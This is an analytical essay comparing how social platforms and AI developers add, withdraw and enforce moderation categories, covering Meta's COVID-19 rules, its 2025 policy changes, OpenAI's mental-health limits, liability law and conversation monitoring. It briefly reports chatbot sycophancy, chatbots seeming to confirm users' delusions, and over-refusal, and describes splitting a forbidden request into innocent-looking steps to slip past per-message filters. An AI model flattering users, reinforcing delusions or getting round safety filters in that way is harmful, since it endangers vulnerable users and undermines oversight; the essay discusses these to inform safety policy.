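The case for cooperation is also good, and douek accepts part of it. Covert networks operate on several platforms at once, and Twitter found 22 accounts related to the Russian operation only after Facebook shared its leads. A StopNCII hash protects someone only on the services that check uploads against it. A small forum could not have collected the 800 versions of the Christchurch video by itself.

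The danger depends on what the companies share. Companies that share a definition of hate speech can still judge a particular cartoon for themselves, but if they share a list of banned cartoons, the first company's judgment can replace everyone else's. Shared lists are therefore easiest to defend for material like child sexual abuse images, where people mostly agree on what belongs on them, and hardest to defend for political speech. Ofcom's approach includes a useful check, because a hash match leads to a judgment about whether the image is illegal instead of being treated as proof that it is.

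### How the five compare

| Decider | Who starts a change | Who is consulted | Who can refuse | What is published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company staff | Policy staff, often after a complaint or a gap in the rules | Other teams and selected experts | Other teams or executives | The final rule, but rarely the discussion |
| Oversight Board | A user who appeals, or Meta | Experts and the public | Meta, for recommendations but not for rulings on posts | Decisions, recommendations and Meta's replies |
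| OpenAI's expert advisers | Usually OpenAI | Clinicians and researchers | OpenAI | Summaries of the work |
| Legislators and regulators | Legislators, or a regulator acting under a law | Companies, campaigners and the public | Legislatures and courts | Laws, proposals and reasons |
| Industry bodies | Member companies and researchers | Mostly members | Any company that declines to adopt the standard | MLCommons' taxonomy, but usually not the contents of hash databases |

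Company staff are the only ones in the table who can create a category within days, and they are also the least answerable to others. A company facing an urgent harm could reasonably write a temporary rule by itself if it published its reasons and set a date for outside review. Facebook's forum did not do this in 2018, and OpenAI set no such date for its two new categories.

### When the customer writes the policy

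With a policy-adaptive classifier such as gpt-oss-safeguard, the developer supplies the model and the customer writes the rule, so the customer decides what counts as a harm. But the developer still influences which rules work, because the way it trains the model determines how well the model applies them. For example, a school could ban requests for fake sick notes and find that the classifier catches only half of them.

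This arrangement lets people with local knowledge write the rules. An Indian news site could tell the classifier that journalists there often re-share their own work, a habit that Facebook's standard spam classifier did not take into account. But a customer could also write a bad rule. For example, an employer could use the same model to flag staff messages about joining a union, and would not have to publish that policy or consult anyone.

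Whether the developer can refuse depends on how it supplies the model. A company that runs the classifier on its own servers can set terms of use and close the account of a customer who breaks them. But OpenAI can't withdraw the copies of gpt-oss-safeguard that people have already downloaded, though the law may still forbid what a customer does with one.

Responsibility for noticing new harms also passes to the customer. OpenAI can't see the messages processed by downloaded copies of its model. A small company that uses one sees only its own traffic and probably has no equivalent of YouTube's Intelligence Desk. If ten such companies each receive three messages of a new kind in a month, all of them may dismiss them as oddities, though someone who saw all 30 together might recognise a new harm.

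## What happens when a category is wrong, too broad or no longer wanted?

On February 8, 2021, Facebook banned the claim that COVID-19 was man-made, and it dropped the ban 107 days later, on May 26. Facebook ended the rule with a one-paragraph announcement, but the rule's effects are harder to undo. Deleted posts and account penalties can remain, and a classifier trained under the old rule will keep applying it until someone changes the classifier.

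### The ban on "man-made"

Before the pandemic, Facebook removed misinformation only when local experts warned that a particular post could lead to imminent physical harm. In January 2020 it began to ban whole categories of false claims worldwide, according to *Meta Asks Oversight Board to Advise on COVID-19 Misinformation Policies* (Clegg, 2022). Meta (2022) says it banned such claims only during a public health emergency, and only if health authorities said that the claim was false and that it could directly contribute to imminent physical harm.

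Facebook did not at first ban theories about the origin of the virus. In March 2020, Meta's *Combating COVID-19 Misinformation Across Our Apps* (2020) gave them as an example of claims that "don't directly result in physical harm", which the company left to fact-checkers. In February 2021, Facebook banned the claim that the virus was man-made, along with claims that vaccines were toxic or caused autism. Facebook said it had consulted the World Health Organization (WHO) and others (dated updates in Rosen, 2020, *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation*).

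The harm from claiming that a laboratory made the virus is hard to see, since people who believe it can still wear masks and get vaccinated. An internal email from July 2021, reproduced in the court filing *Index of Exhibits* (2023), suggests that Facebook couldn't explain the harm either. An employee told Nick Clegg, who ran the company's global affairs, that Facebook had removed four claims because it was "under pressure from the administration and others to do more", and wrote, "We shouldn't have done it." Fact-checkers had rated the claims false, but Facebook apparently had no assessment of their harm.

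The email does not show that any official asked for this particular ban. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained in a letter (Meta, 2024) that the Biden administration had pressed the company for months to censor COVID-19 content, but he accepted that the decisions were Meta's own.

The evidence on the origin of the virus was still inconclusive when Facebook dropped the ban. A joint study by the WHO and China had found a laboratory leak "extremely unlikely", according to ClickOrlando's *Facebook no longer removing posts claiming COVID-19 is man-made* (2021). But President Biden had since ordered aides to investigate, Reuters reported, and Facebook gave "ongoing investigations" as its reason. Its rule applied only to false claims, and Facebook could hardly call this claim false while governments were still investigating it.

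Meta's published totals cover all its banned COVID-19 claims together, so they do not show how many posts the ban removed. Meta made 27 million removals between March 2020 and July 2022 and reversed 1.3 million of them on appeal, according to the Oversight Board's *Removal of COVID-19 misinformation*. That reversal rate of about 5% is not an error rate, because Meta did not review every appeal, and a reviewer who looked at a post about a man-made virus in March 2021 would have upheld the removal under the rule then in force.

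Facebook's announcement in May covered only future posts. In it, the company did not offer to restore old posts or cancel penalties, although it had warned in February that it might remove accounts and groups that repeatedly shared the banned claims. The announcement also dealt with only one of the four doubtful claims. Facebook was still moving the other three from removal to reduced distribution when the employee wrote to Clegg seven weeks later.

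### An emergency rule without an end date

By mid-2022 the list had 80 claims, and Meta asked the Oversight Board whether to keep removing them. Vaccines were available, the virus had become less deadly and reliable information was easier to find. Meta had not asked the health authorities to reassess the claims, and it told the Board it had no information showing that any of them had stopped being false or harmful. Meta had already changed its position on at least two, one about the virus's origin and one about its death rate.

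The Board replied in April 2023 that Meta should keep removing harmful claims while the WHO's global emergency lasted, but that such exceptional measures "must be temporary". It wanted Meta to reassess each of the 80 claims with a wider range of experts, including dissenters, and to repeat the review on a published schedule, such as every three or six months.

Two weeks later, on May 5, the WHO ended the emergency. According to Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a PAO on the Removal of COVID-19 Misinformation*, the company then dropped the rules worldwide and declined to review the individual claims. In countries that still had a declared emergency, it would remove a banned claim only if someone brought the post to its attention.

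Skipping the review was a mistake, even though it saved work on rules that were about to lapse. Meta never found out which of the other claims had been wrong or harmless, and it will need to know that when it writes a list for the next pandemic.

Meta's COVID-19 policy could end because it applied only during an emergency. But that condition covered the whole policy and depended on the WHO, whose emergency declaration lasted more than three years. Nothing in the policy required Meta to reconsider an individual bad claim during that time.

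The rules may have had little effect by the end. In three weeks of March 2022, posts about COVID-19 made up 1–2% of views on Facebook in the United States, and Meta estimated that about 0.1% of those views were of posts that broke its misinformation rules, or one or two in every 100,000 of all views there. But the figure might have been higher without the rules, and Meta had no comparable measurement from before they were introduced.

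### How a withdrawn rule stays in force

Meta had trained classifiers in 19 languages to enforce the COVID-19 policy. Suppose one of them learned from 100,000 posts that reviewers had marked as violations, and 5,000 of those said that the virus was man-made. Removing that claim from the written policy doesn't change the classifier, which will keep scoring such posts as likely violations. If engineers retrain it on the same data, it will learn the withdrawn rule again. If they only delete the 5,000 posts, it may still flag the claim because posts that make it share many words with posts that make banned claims, so the engineers have to relabel the 5,000 posts as allowed.

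Meta told the Board that any change to how it enforced the COVID-19 rules would take about six months to implement, which is longer than it banned claims that the virus was man-made. Removing one claim from the list may well be quicker than changing the whole policy, but reviewers would still need new instructions.

A classifier that takes the written policy as an input should avoid the problem, but it may not. DynaGuard kept flagging most content after researchers deleted the relevant rule.

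Warning labels can also stay on posts after a fact-checker changes the rating that prompted them. In March 2020, Facebook put warnings on about 40 million posts based on about 4,000 fact-checking articles, an average of about 10,000 posts per article. It could do this because its software looked for duplicates of each story that a fact-checker had rated false. If the fact-checker later changes a rating, the company has to find all the copies again. Even if Meta drops its ban on a claim, fact-checkers can still rate the claim false, because they are independent of the company.

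### Meta's changes of January 2025

In January 2025, Meta narrowed several rules under the slogan "More Speech and Fewer Mistakes". It relaxed its limits on speech about immigration and transgender identity, and allowed some insults against women and gay people that it had banned. It also replaced its fact-checkers in the United States with notes written by users. For less serious violations, it switched off much of its automated detection and waited for users to report posts.

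Meta's stated reason was that it made too many mistakes. It estimated that one or two of every ten removals might have been wrong. That is a good reason to raise thresholds or check posts more carefully before removing them, which Meta also did. It is a weaker reason to change the definition of hateful conduct, because a rule's strictness doesn't determine how accurately a company enforces it. The new definitions reflected a different view of what people should be allowed to say.

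Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) states that weekly enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by more than 75%. But a company can make fewer mistakes by removing less, without becoming more accurate. If 15% of its removals are wrong and it removes half as many posts at the same error rate, it makes half as many mistakes.

Precision, the share of removals that were correct, is a better measure, but its improvement is less clear. In the third quarter of 2025, Meta reported worldwide precision for the first time, at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, so about one removal in ten was wrong. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives averages for mid-2026 of around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so Instagram has probably improved since 2025. The only figure for the period before the changes is Meta's rough estimate that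 one or two removals in ten were wrong.

Meta says the prevalence of most kinds of violating content has stayed about the same. The main exception is violent and graphic content on Facebook. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* noted that the first increase came while Meta was removing less content overall. The table shows the share of views and the reason Meta gave for each change.

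| Period | Share of Facebook views | Meta's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Before the changes | 0.06–0.07% | |
| First quarter of 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and its own work to reduce mistakes |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely changes to reviewer training |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection technology |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

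The share roughly tripled, but some of that increase comes from how reviewers label the samples Meta uses to measure the share. Meta acknowledges that its effort to make fewer mistakes contributed to the first rise.

A Meta spokesman told AFP's *Watchdog* (2026) that the prevalence of hateful conduct "did not increase throughout 2025". This is weak evidence that users saw no more abuse, because Meta measures prevalence against its current rules. Suppose 100 in every million views were of posts that broke the old rule, and the new rule allows the posts that received 40 of those views. If views of all these posts then rise by 50%, only 90 of the 150 views count as violations, so the reported prevalence falls by 10% even though people see more of what Meta used to ban.

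### The critics' evidence

CCDH, the non-profit that also counted Grok's sexualised images, avoided this problem by applying the same definitions to both periods. It used AI models to classify nearly 8 million Facebook comments to 100 members of the US House of Representatives, half from each party, in the six months before and after the changes. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* (2026) gives the counts. Total comments also rose, from 2.2 million to 5.6 million, so the table includes the rate per 10,000 comments.

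| Type of comment | Number before | Number after | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats of violence | 1,800 | 7,600 | 8 | 14 |
| Targeted hate | 6,900 | More than 30,000 | 31 | About 54 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 71 | 71 |

The number of threats quadrupled, but their rate rose by about two-thirds, and the rate of bullying did not change. Much of the increase therefore came from the extra comments, which Meta encouraged by recommending more political posts. The count matters more to a lawmaker who receives four times as many threats, but the rate is a better measure of whether moderation got worse, and for threats and hate it probably did.

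The study is limited because the models' classifications were right only about 79% of the time, and because the political climate changed in the same month as Meta's rules, when a new president took office. But Meta's own figures are consistent with the study's findings. The company's automatic removals of harmful content fell from 35 million to 17.2 million between the two periods, while user reports rose only from 3 million to 3.5 million.

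Meta still banned death threats. Many of the comments that CCDH cited disappeared shortly before it published the report, which suggests that they still broke Meta's rules. For threats, the damage seems to have come from weaker detection rather than narrower definitions.

### OpenAI's limits on ChatGPT

OpenAI made ChatGPT more cautious in 2025 while adding its mental-health categories. On October 14, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company would soon relax the restrictions in most cases. He said the restrictions had made ChatGPT less useful and less enjoyable for many people with no mental-health problems, and that OpenAI had now managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues". OpenAI also planned to allow erotica for age-verified adults from December, but postponed that change to 2026.

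There is a fair case for loosening restrictions that apply to all users, because most of those users don't need them. OpenAI estimates that well under 1% of weekly users show signs of psychosis, mania or heightened attachment to the model.

The evidence was thinner than Altman's announcement implied. In the measurements OpenAI published 13 days later, clinicians still found more than half as many poor replies on psychosis and mania from the new model as from an older one. An age check keeps out children but not lonely or manic adults, and a sexual relationship with a chatbot could easily deepen the emotional reliance that OpenAI had just begun to test for. Carozza and Nossel note that Altman drew heavy criticism for a "seemingly cavalier approach to mental health".

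OpenAI also can't make ChatGPT less cautious just by rewriting its policy, because it trained some of that caution into the model. The company has to retrain the model or give it new instructions, then test whether its replies to people in distress have become worse.

### Do review dates, archives and audits help?

A review date would have made only a small difference to Facebook's ban on claims that COVID-19 was man-made. If the company had promised in February 2021 to reconsider the ban after three months, the review would have fallen on May 8, 18 days before the company dropped the ban anyway. A review date would have helped more with the claims that stayed on the list for two years or more without being reviewed. No one has tested this, since Meta did not adopt the Oversight Board's review schedule.

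The Board also asked for a log of changes to the list of claims, because users couldn't see when Meta had added or dropped one. Meta agreed in part and said it would archive the claims it no longer enforced against. An archive lets outsiders find errors, though it doesn't prevent them. Outsiders can date the ban on claims that COVID-19 was man-made because Facebook kept its old announcements on the same page as the new ones. If a company also keeps an internal record of the rule and its version with every removal, it can find the affected posts on the day it withdraws the rule, restore them and cancel the strikes.

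Error audits have the best record of the three. Meta's *Precision* describes how people relabel a sample of removed posts, sometimes with a second reviewer and a third to settle disagreements. Meta says these measurements detected a bug in late 2025 that briefly more than doubled the number of wrongful removals. But auditors check removals against the current policy, so they can't tell whether the policy itself is wrong. In March 2021, they would have marked the deletion of a post claiming COVID-19 was man-made as correct, because the policy banned that claim at the time.

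A company can test whether a measure is worth keeping by withdrawing it from some users and comparing the results. Meta did this with the neutral labels that directed people to its COVID-19 information centre. One group of users kept seeing the labels as before, two saw them less often and one saw none. Misinformation was not significantly more common in the groups with fewer labels or none, and people who saw each label once every 30 days were the most likely to click on it. Meta cut the labels back in December 2022 and then stopped using them. Bans are harder to test this way, because few companies would let even 1% of their users promote bleach as a cure, and posts from those users could reach everyone else.

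For emergency rules, the choice of default matters as much as the date. A busy company may lose a good rule by neglecting to renew it, while a bad rule that continues unless someone objects can last for years. It would make sense to let bans on disputed factual claims lapse by default, and to keep bans on directly dangerous advice, such as drinking bleach, until a review finds a reason to end them.

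## Where does the comparison between platforms and AI systems break down?

A platform moderates what its users say to one another, while an AI developer moderates conversations between users and its own model. *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation* (Appel, 2024) compares platforms and AI systems on 21 features and finds 12 in common, such as recording what users do and moderating content. Appel concludes that the differences are mostly of degree, so lessons from platforms should carry over. The table shows four features on which the two differ.

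| Feature | Generative AI | Social media |
|---|---|---|
| Connects users to each other | No | Yes |
| Acts as the user's conversation partner | Yes | No |
| Moderates content before the user receives it | Yes | No |
| Hides most of its moderation from the user | Yes | No |

The contrast in timing is overstated, because Facebook blocked at upload most of the copies of the Christchurch video that it found. Counting features also doesn't show how much each one matters. For example, the absence of other users is a single difference, but it removes one of the main ways platforms learn about a harm.

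### What developers could copy from platforms

Carozza and Nossel, the two Oversight Board members, argue that AI companies risk repeating the platforms' mistakes with more serious consequences. They point out that Meta has roughly 80 pages of community standards for its platforms, but its chatbot, Meta AI, has a use policy of just over three pages. OpenAI's guidelines are just over 1,000 words long. Carozza and Nossel call such policies "paper-thin" and expect words like "impersonation" and "disinformation" to raise the same questions of interpretation as they do on social media. They also want chatbot users to be able to object to harmful or false answers, get a reply and, in severe cases, reach a human.

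They are right about the undefined words. The page counts are weaker evidence, because a use policy mainly tells people what they may ask a model to do. Developers set rules for the model's answers elsewhere, as OpenAI did in its guides to signs of psychosis and mania. Facebook also kept its detailed instructions for reviewers private until 2018. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied the policies of 14 consumer AI tools in *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy* and found them comprehensive in outlining moderation practices. But a policy can mention every subject without defining its terms.

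In *Speed-Running Content Moderation*, an essay from Forum AI, a former member of Meta's generative AI team argues that platforms spent fifteen years asking whether a post should stay up, when they should have asked what they wanted people to see. A chatbot has no post to take down, so its developer has to decide what a good answer would be. The essay favours answers that qualified experts would consider reasonable. Forum AI evaluates chatbots' answers, and its business depends on such expert judgments. Relying on experts also doesn't end the disputes, since the clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI often disagreed.

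On the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Sullivan and Iyer, 2025), Iyer, who used to work on moderation data at Meta, said the company could reduce measured hate speech and bullying to fairly low numbers partly because it had written the definitions. People kept reporting harms that the definitions left out. "Nice sweater", for example, breaks no bullying rule but can be an insult, so Iyer would ask users whether anyone has bullied them. Sullivan, who runs an industry partnership on trust and safety, wanted developers to pay more attention to finished products and less to models. Iyer thought some problems, such as a chatbot's flattery, were better fixed earlier in development.

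### The case that the comparison misleads

Hinduja (2026) argues in *AI Is Not Social Media. New Child Safety Laws Should Reflect That* that thirty years of child-safety policy have rested on the question "Who is talking to your child?" On social media, the danger comes from another person, but a general-purpose chatbot has no other person behind it, so rules designed to keep predators and bullies away from children don't address its risks.

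Hinduja's main example is the GUARD Act, a US bill that would bar minors from AI companions. A Senate committee approved it unanimously in April 2026. The bill's definition of a companion includes chatbots that simulate a relationship and engage with users' "emotional disclosures". Hinduja thinks a homework assistant could qualify if a teenager mentions having had a bad day. Hinduja also argues that a ban could drive teenagers to offshore services, or to models without guardrails that run on their own devices. That is plausible, but Hinduja doesn't estimate how many would switch.

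This is a good argument against copying the platforms' rules, but a weaker one against learning from how platforms found and measured harm. Like Appel, Hinduja recommends independent audits and access for researchers. Hinduja also makes an exception for companion apps, which are built to simulate a relationship. For those apps, *Governing AI Companionship* (Wu, 2026) draws on the regulation of harmful content and addictive design on social media.

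An article from Brookings, a US research institution, objects to the comparison even for companion apps and calls for public-health regulation instead. It argues that the usual approach to technology treats a product's release as desirable and irreversible, and so endorses products that need scrutiny. Much of the platform record fits that description, since companies usually wrote their rules after the harm had appeared.

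### Private conversations have no bystanders

Anyone who sees a harmful public post can report it, but in a private chat only the user is there to report the harm, and they may not recognise it. For example, someone who believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts is unlikely to report a chatbot for agreeing with them.

People who are threatened in public posts on a platform can save the posts themselves, but people outside an AI chat can't see its messages, even if they suspect a danger. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan threats and violence against her. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that OpenAI said it had suspended the account on April 8, when it first learned of the situation. Her lawyer said the company had refused to act for months. The judge kept the account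 blocked and ordered OpenAI to give her legal team the chat logs.

Private chats also give AI developers no data on how content spreads between users. According to *Speed-Running Content Moderation*, a platform's misinformation classifier could mostly ignore a post's wording and look at how quickly people reshared it. AI developers can still compare accounts, as Anthropic did with the operation that ran more than 100 fake personas, but they have to rely much more on the text.

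This makes new harms harder to notice. The disadvantage is smaller than it sounds, because platforms often failed to act on the reports they received, as with the fake video of Haifa. Once a developer notices a harm, it can understand the harm better than a platform could, because it can read both sides of the conversation from the beginning.

### The model writes the content

Section 230 shields platforms from liability for users' posts, but it treats anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating information as a provider of that information. A developer will therefore struggle to argue that its model's sentences came from somebody else. An expert quoted by Fortune (2025) said the protection "almost certainly" does not extend to AI-generated content.

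By April 2026, no court had settled whether Section 230 protects AI output, because AI companies had avoided raising the question. Tran (2026), in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*, suggests that they feared a ruling that AI output isn't speech, which would deprive them of both Section 230 and the First Amendment as defences. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, brought by the mother of a 14-year-old who died by suicide, the judge wrote that the company had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". The case went ahead on the theory that the chatbot was a defective product, and the parties settled in early 2026.

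AI developers can win defamation suits without Section 230. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) describes *Walters v. OpenAI*, in which ChatGPT had falsely linked a radio host to embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI because its warnings meant that no reasonable person would take the output as fact. A Munich court was stricter with Google, treating its AI search summaries as the company's own content and temporarily barring it from repeating false claims about two publishers, as Techdirt reported in July 2026.

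The legal gap between platforms and developers is narrowing in places. A California jury found Meta and YouTube liable in March 2026 for allegedly addictive features, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta From Claims* (2026). In August, the Ninth Circuit held that Meta could not immediately appeal a lower court's refusal to grant it Section 230 immunity. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, objects that such rulings expose services of every size to long and expensive lawsuits. But platforms still win cases about users' posts, including one in November that Goldman (2026) reports in *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*.

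Greater liability should make AI developers adapt faster than platforms. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) argues that developers' moderation is probably much more effective than platforms' because developers control both the content and the checks on it, and because their legal protection is uncertain. Grok is a clear counterexample because it produced millions of sexualised images even though xAI controlled both.

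Liability could also discourage a company from looking for harm, because whatever it finds may become evidence against it. OpenAI is fighting a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University partly by arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. But the court in *Walters* treated OpenAI's extensive work on reducing false statements as evidence that the company had not been negligent.

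A White House proposal from March 2026 could weaken the pressure on developers. It recommends that states not hold them liable for other people's unlawful use of their models. Tran expects narrow duties, such as having a crisis protocol, to survive such a rule. A law requiring developers to update their safeguards as people's behaviour changes would be easier to challenge, although that kind of duty is the most useful against new harms.

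### Harm that builds up over many messages

Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, call this problem "conversational risk accumulation". A conversation qualifies if it meets three conditions:

- The conversation as a whole breaks a policy.
- Every exchange, scored alone, stays below the filter's threshold.
- A system that scores each exchange together with the earlier ones would detect the risk.

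For example, a user could ask for a forbidden procedure one innocent-looking step at a time, or collect harmless facts about a person that together reveal where they live. The definition excludes harms that even the full conversation would not reveal.

Platforms dealt with covert influence campaigns by examining whole networks of accounts, and a developer can likewise examine whole conversations. But the people who run such a network usually know what they are doing, while a user who becomes dependent on a chatbot may have no plan. The chatbot's replies may also be making the dependence worse.

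Making the ordinary filter stricter is a poor solution. If it wrongly flags one harmless message in 1,000 and its errors are independent, a harmless conversation of 500 messages has a 39% chance of at least one false alarm. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) also warns that aggressive intervention makes a model refuse too much. Its proposed monitor, TrajSafe, follows the conversation and chooses from responses that include asking about the user's intent, redirecting the conversation and refusing.

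In 2026 OpenAI described "safety summaries" that help ChatGPT take account of risks that become clear only over time. Users in its tests had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without the summaries, so the feature doesn't seem to make ordinary chats worse. It focuses on self-harm and harm to others, so it doesn't cover emotional reliance that involves neither. Harm that becomes clear only over time is the difference that most clearly makes adaptation harder, because a filter needs far more context to find it and a company needs whole conversations to test the filter.

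### A developer can change the speaker

A platform can remove users' posts but can't retrain the users, so it can't change the behaviour of millions of them as quickly as a developer can change how its model answers everyone. According to *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025), in April 2025 OpenAI rolled back, within about a week, an update that had made ChatGPT too flattering.

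*Speed-Running Content Moderation* argues that developers should invest mostly in training, use input checks mainly to understand the user's situation, and use output checks as a last resort. This makes sense for harms the developer already understands. For a new harm, a filter or an added instruction is usually quicker to introduce and easier to withdraw than retraining, and it can protect people while the developer works on the model. Restoring an earlier version of the model helps only if that version didn't have the problem.

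Training can also make moderation harder for users to notice, a problem that platforms mostly avoid. When Instagram deleted the breast cancer post, the user who posted it knew and could appeal. A chatbot may instead give a vaguer answer. Appel notes that users don't necessarily realise this is moderation, so they have no decision to appeal. Developers therefore miss complaints about excessive caution as well as reports of harm. Carozza and Nossel's proposal for a right to object would help only with answers that users recognise as faulty.

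### Open weights can't be recalled

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so anyone can run a copy. If a new harm appears, the developer can correct its own copy and publish a new version, but it can't make anyone else install it. Iyer also pointed to research suggesting that fine-tuning a model to suppress an ability may leave the ability in place, so other people can undo the change.

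Copies of the Christchurch video were also hard to recall, but people had to upload them to a platform to reach a large audience, where the platform could check them. Someone running a model on a laptop doesn't have to upload anything, so the developer has to find as many harms as possible before release, when it has the least experience of how people will use the model.

Businesses that build products on open-weight models can still add their own filters and update them whenever they like. This protects their customers, but it doesn't stop someone who downloads the model to avoid filters.

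### One model, many sets of rules

A restaurant's support bot can refuse to write a screenplay, but a general chatbot should usually help. If both use the same model, the developer can't train it to refuse every screenplay. The developer has to set limits that apply everywhere and let each business add its own, perhaps with a classifier that reads a written policy. Majumdar and colleagues tested this kind of classifier on Bluesky's rules.

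AI systems are easier to adapt locally than platforms. A business can restrict its bot to a few subjects, which also blocks many harms nobody has thought of yet. *Generative AI as Digital Media* suggests that customised bots could reduce the power of a few companies to impose one culture's rules on everyone, but could also create narrower echo chambers.

Changing an AI model is harder when many businesses build different products on it. Training the model to avoid discussing drug doses may protect teenagers on a companion app but make a hospital's assistant useless. A platform also has to consider different groups of users, but it can see them all using its own product, while an AI developer may not know what every business has built.

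*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) similarly argues that written rules are not a complete policy, because moderation is also a way for a community to govern itself and let its norms and definitions change. Members of a forum can argue about a rule and persuade the moderators to revise it. People in separate private chats never see each other's problems, so the developer or the business needs another way to learn that a rule no longer fits.

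### What could replace user reports?

Developers can study samples of conversations without having staff read them all. Anthropic's Clio uses AI models to extract the subject of each chat, remove personal details and group similar chats. It drops small groups, and another model checks the summaries for private information. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) shows that private information can still leak from such a system. *Urania* (2025) proposes an alternative that uses differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any one person's data can affect the results.

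These privacy protections can hide new harms. If one conversation in 100,000 involves a new harm, a sample of 1.5 million would contain about 15 of them. *CLIOPATRA* gives the example of a system that drops groups of fewer than 50 conversations. Such a system would discard all 15 if it put them in a group of their own.

Researchers can detect harms without relying on user reports by searching conversations for a particular pattern, though they have to decide what to look for. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, and roughly one in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. Actual distortion was less common.

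Incident databases can include harms that a developer overlooked or preferred not to publish, but their coverage is very poor. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) tried to count conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. It found no public source with complete data. After removing duplicates and general news stories, it had one individual case from 2024 and three from 2025. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of its weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning, so even if most of them receive good replies, the true number of cases over those two years must be far higher than four.

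The databases are more useful for tracking what companies do afterwards. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) examined records of ChatGPT's harmful replies to vulnerable users and classed OpenAI's longer-term changes as "announced only". Such records depend heavily on news reports and lawsuits, so they probably miss harms that nobody has publicised.

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* proposes collecting reports directly from the public, as health agencies do for suspected vaccine side effects and aviation authorities do for safety problems. One report proves little, but many similar ones could reveal a harm that no one had thought to look for. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) gathered 185 such reports from people who said a chatbot had harmed their mental health, or from their relatives, partners and friends. Many described delusions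 that the chatbot had seemed to confirm. The reports are unverified and come from people who wanted to report harm, so they can't show how common such harm is or whether the chatbot caused it.

Someone also has to act on the reports. In *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026), a few users of companion apps told interviewers that when they reported harm, the companies deflected, blamed them or did not answer. An independent body would have less reason to dismiss complaints, but it would need the developer's help to check the conversations.

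Surveys reach people who would never file a report. Hinduja and a colleague found that nearly half of teenage chatbot users had had at least one harmful experience. That figure covers everything from misinformation to the promotion of self-harm, so it is of little use for estimating how common the most serious harms are. Repeating the survey with separate figures for each harm would show which were becoming more common.

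Outside researchers still have little access to private chats. Appel describes the platforms' own research programmes as helpful but imperfect, and recommends lasting access, privacy protections and legal protection for legitimate research. In August 2026, Hinduja was still asking Congress to create a legal way for independent researchers to study AI companies' data. Until one exists, users can donate their own chats without a company's permission, but this leaves out anyone unwilling to share them.
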